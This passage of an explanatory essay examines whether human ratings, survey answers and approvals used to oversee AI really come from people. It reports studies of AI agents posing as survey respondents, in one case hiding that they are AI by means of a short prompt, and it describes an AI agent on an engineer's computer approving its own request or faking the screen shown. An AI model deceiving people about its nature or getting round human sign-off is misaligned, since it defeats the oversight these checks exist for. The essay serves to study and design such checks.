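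Ordinary commercial agents are less deceptive. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three browser agents to fill in a survey (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Gemini refused all 90 times. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed 7 of 30. Agents that finished a survey nearly always admitted to being AI when asked. This offers little protection against a determined cheat, since Westwood's program needed only a prompt of about 500 words to hide that it was AI.

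### How common AI respondents are

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their software flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) as automated, and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts. Language models given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

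Prolific built the detection software and paid for the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the software caught all 125 surveys that agents completed in a trial and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. The low rates on most platforms are further evidence that it rarely flags real people. It is less certain how often the software misses agents, because the trial used four commercial chatbots and one agent Prolific had built, so no outsider was trying to beat the check. Westwood objects that other researchers cannot test the software because Prolific has not given them access.

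Its competitor CloudResearch reports that its system caught every one of more than 500 agents and wrongly flagged under 1% of people. The company offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that gets past it. A team from MIT is to judge the contest, with 500 people and 500 agents, and publish the error rates. The contest is a better test than a company's own trial because the entrants have a reason to look for weaknesses.

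*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher numbers. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and human respondents online failed as rarely as the people tested in person, about 4% of respondents were agents on the best platform and 40% on the worst. But people rushing through a survey at home may fail more often, so these estimates could be too high.

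Leib Litman of CloudResearch traced some apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the survey money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs.

Checking respondents against official records can make a survey less accurate. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of screening 11,114 American adults who had answered a poll in November 2024. Matching them to a national voter file increased the poll's error because it removed valid respondents who were not registered to vote or whose details didn't match the file.

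### How often people pass on a chatbot's answers

In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated, using a text classifier and keystroke records, that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. The estimate drew attention to the problem, but it came from a small study of a task that chatbots do well.

Xu and Malkin looked for AI use in an ordinary five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected people of using AI if they copied the questions and pasted in long passages, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users across the main groups chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people.

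The researchers then disabled pasting for another group on MTurk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of this group still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence because it draws on people's actual ChatGPT histories. The study covers 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matches the times of their chats to 712,930 survey submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it helped with only 1% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those.

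Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for other submissions. They also approved all 60 submissions that had a payment decision on Prolific and whose chats showed a rule against using AI.

About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector of AI-written text can't help there, because it examines only open-ended answers. This is a particular problem for AI training, where raters often just click the better of two answers.

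The 1% figure could be too low, because three quarters of the donors also used other AI services and the researchers did not see those chats. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. Contractors who rate chatbot answers all day may behave differently from people who take short surveys.

Asking people directly would have missed most of this. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly admitted ever using AI on a study. The researchers gave other workers a list of statements and asked only how many were true, so nobody had to admit using AI. Comparing answers to lists with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate of 14%. Yet about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If they resembled the donors, at least 43% of all workers had used it on a study. Some may have forgotten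 a single use from years ago.

### Detectors of AI-written text

The usual remedy is a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Some of these detectors measure how easily a language model can predict each word, and others are trained on many examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds use only the text, so the limit on judging by output applies to them.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to use more predictable words, which detectors can mistake for AI writing. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the share wrongly labelled fell to about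 12%, so using AI could help an honest writer avoid suspicion.

Some newer detectors are much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. They found that one, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of human-written text and missed little AI text.

Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, provide an indirect check on a far larger scale. Using credits and a discount from Pangram, they looked for AI writing in nearly all American science and engineering dissertations from 2019 to 2026. They found none before 2023 and AI writing in 29% of those from 2026. It was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, but a detector that misclassified their English as AI writing would also have flagged their dissertations from 2019.

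This is encouraging for long documents, but a rater may write only a sentence. In Hager and colleagues' test, GPTZero was correct on about 77% of single conversations. According to Cox, the contractors who check other contractors' work for OpenAI may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because internal rules describe them as unreliable. The checkers look for repetitive words, odd punctuation and very fast work, and must not tell suspects what raised suspicion. This secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes it hard for an innocent person to answer the accusation.

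Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest raters. Suppose a firm has 1,000 raters, 10% of whom cheat. Its detector catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest raters. It flags 80 cheats and 18 of the 900 honest raters, so about 18% of those it flags are honest. The table shows how that percentage changes with the share of cheats.

| Raters who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest raters flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
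|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 30% | 240 | 14 | 6% |

Prolific says that 98.7% of the answers its text detector flags are AI-written, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human answers. Both figures can be true in a test where many of the answers are AI-written. But if only 1% were AI-written, the same 0.6% error rate would mean that more than a third of the flagged answers were human, even if the detector caught every AI answer.

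Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, since a few people do most of the cheating. An honest rater with a 2% risk of a false flag on each of 50 tasks has a 64% chance of at least one, but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. Someone who cheats on half the tasks would collect about 20 flags. This calculation assumes that false flags are independent. If a detector consistently misclassifies an honest person's writing style, it may flag that person many times, and the flags will look like proof of cheating.

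### When the hidden judge resembles the model

A rater who copies a chatbot can do more damage than one who clicks at random. Suppose people prefer a correct but hesitant answer to a confident wrong one 60% of the time, while a chatbot chooses the wrong one 90% of the time. If 30% of the raters pass on the chatbot's choice, the correct answer wins only 45% of comparisons:

*0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%*

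The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher. If those 30% clicked at random instead, the correct answer would still be chosen 57% of the time. One contractor told Cox about clicking at random and sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose.

Language models tend to favour writing like their own. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Training on such ratings rewards a model for sounding like the hidden judge, and the model may share errors that the judge doesn't detect.

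Evaluations have a similar problem. Developers often justify an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people. If the judge agrees with people's own answers 70% of the time, but 30% of the people copied its answers, the measured agreement will be 79%, because the developer has partly compared the judge with itself.

AI ratings are harmful when they are copied and treated as independent human evidence, not in themselves. Google DeepMind openly used a model as the judge in its debate training, and a good model may rate answers better than a bored contractor. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the correct answer in the example would still win 59.5% of comparisons. But on a small project with five raters, one person who copies supplies a fifth of the ratings, which is enough to eliminate the correct answer's lead.

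AI answers in surveys can bias results in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which 10% AI assistance shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which 4.4% inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction.

### How the checks depend on each other

Developers use people to check models, software to check those people, and other people to check the software. Sehgal and colleagues did this too, having GPT-5.6 Luna decide which ChatGPT exchanges had helped with a survey and then comparing its decisions with human judgments of 100 submissions. Agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about AI use by crowd workers and also asked them whether they had used AI to answer the survey.

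Repeating the same checks would not settle the matter. That requires examples whose origin is known independently of the checks. These can be answers that people gave in person, as in the study where 2.4% of such answers failed the AI tests. They can also be writing from before 2023, which Gross and colleagues' results show is useful for finding false accusations. But old writing becomes a poorer guide as people pick up words that chatbots favour.

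### Signed approvals

The bank's engineer also has to prove that they took part in a decision. If an AI agent controls the engineer's computer, it may be able to click "approve" on its own request. A hardware key makes this much harder. It is a small device that holds a secret key and signs an approval only after someone touches it or it recognises their fingerprint.

As in device attestation, the bank's server sends the device a new random number, but here it adds the exact command. The engineer reads the request and places a finger on the sensor. If the print matches, the device signs the number and command together, and the server checks the signature before running the command. The signature is valid only for that number and command, so the agent can't reuse it.

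Companies have begun to sell ways to confirm that whoever checks an AI agent is human. Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that Token has introduced fingerprint checks and that Proof is developing signed authorisation.

A valid signature is good evidence that the engineer was present and consented to something. Whether they consented to this command depends on what their screen showed. A compromised computer could show a request to delete a test file while it sends the device a request to delete the customer database. A device with its own display can prevent this for a short message, such as a payment of $400 to a named supplier, but four hundred lines of code won't fit on it. For most online payments, EU rules already require the approval code to be tied to the amount and the recipient.

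The signature can't show that the engineer understood the request. In Anthropic's permission experiment, most testers let a dangerous command through. Hardware keys might only have turned those testers' clicks into signed approvals, because touching a key takes no more thought than clicking and doesn't reduce automation bias. The engineer may also have asked a chatbot whether to approve, which wouldn't change the signature.

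Signatures are still useful for a few important decisions. The bank could require two engineers to sign before new payment code goes live, so that neither an agent nor one careless person can release it alone. The signatures also show who approved what, but managers shouldn't treat them as proof of a proper review.

### Supervised rooms and known experts

A developer that needs to be sure people made the judgments can watch them work. Raters come to a room, leave their phones outside and use computers that open only the task. Xu and Malkin suggest a cheaper version in which survey platforms use locked-down browsers, as some universities do for exams taken at home. This blocks chatbots on the same computer, but raters can still use one on their phones. Mercor, one of the firms that supplies contractors for AI training, requires time-tracking software, according to Futurism. Such software can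 show that somebody spent three minutes on a task, but not whether they made the judgment themselves.

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 comparisons that take three minutes each, or 500 hours of work. At $15 an hour, online raters cost $7,500. If they worked in person in groups of 20, they would need a room for 25 hours. If the room and a supervisor together cost $80 an hour, and each rater gets an hour's paid travel for every four hours of work, the total is about $11,400. Hiring specialists adds far more than meeting in person does, because 500 hours at $150 an hour cost $75,000, even without a room.

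Requiring people to work in person also limits who can take part. Gordon told Retraction Watch that going back to only in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", since they usually reach a less diverse group. A developer could instead have a few hundred people work in person and compare their answers with those of online raters. A large difference would be a warning sign of AI use, but not proof. Xu and Malkin found that students in their supervised pilot also differed from online participants in other ways, such as rarely visiting other websites.

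For hard questions, the best judges are often a few experts the developer knows by name, like the researchers who graded the AI papers for Kirgis and colleagues. Asking experts for their reasons tests their understanding, which a signature can't do. Experts may still use AI. David Harvey did when he assessed OpenAI's multiplication method, but he disclosed it, so readers could take it into account.

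Such disclosure is rare among newly trained scientists. Gross and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of dissertations from 2026 mention using AI, although their detector found AI writing in 29%. They worry that students are giving AI some of the work that would have made them experts. If so, developers will find it harder to recruit people who can judge an AI's answer without help from another AI.
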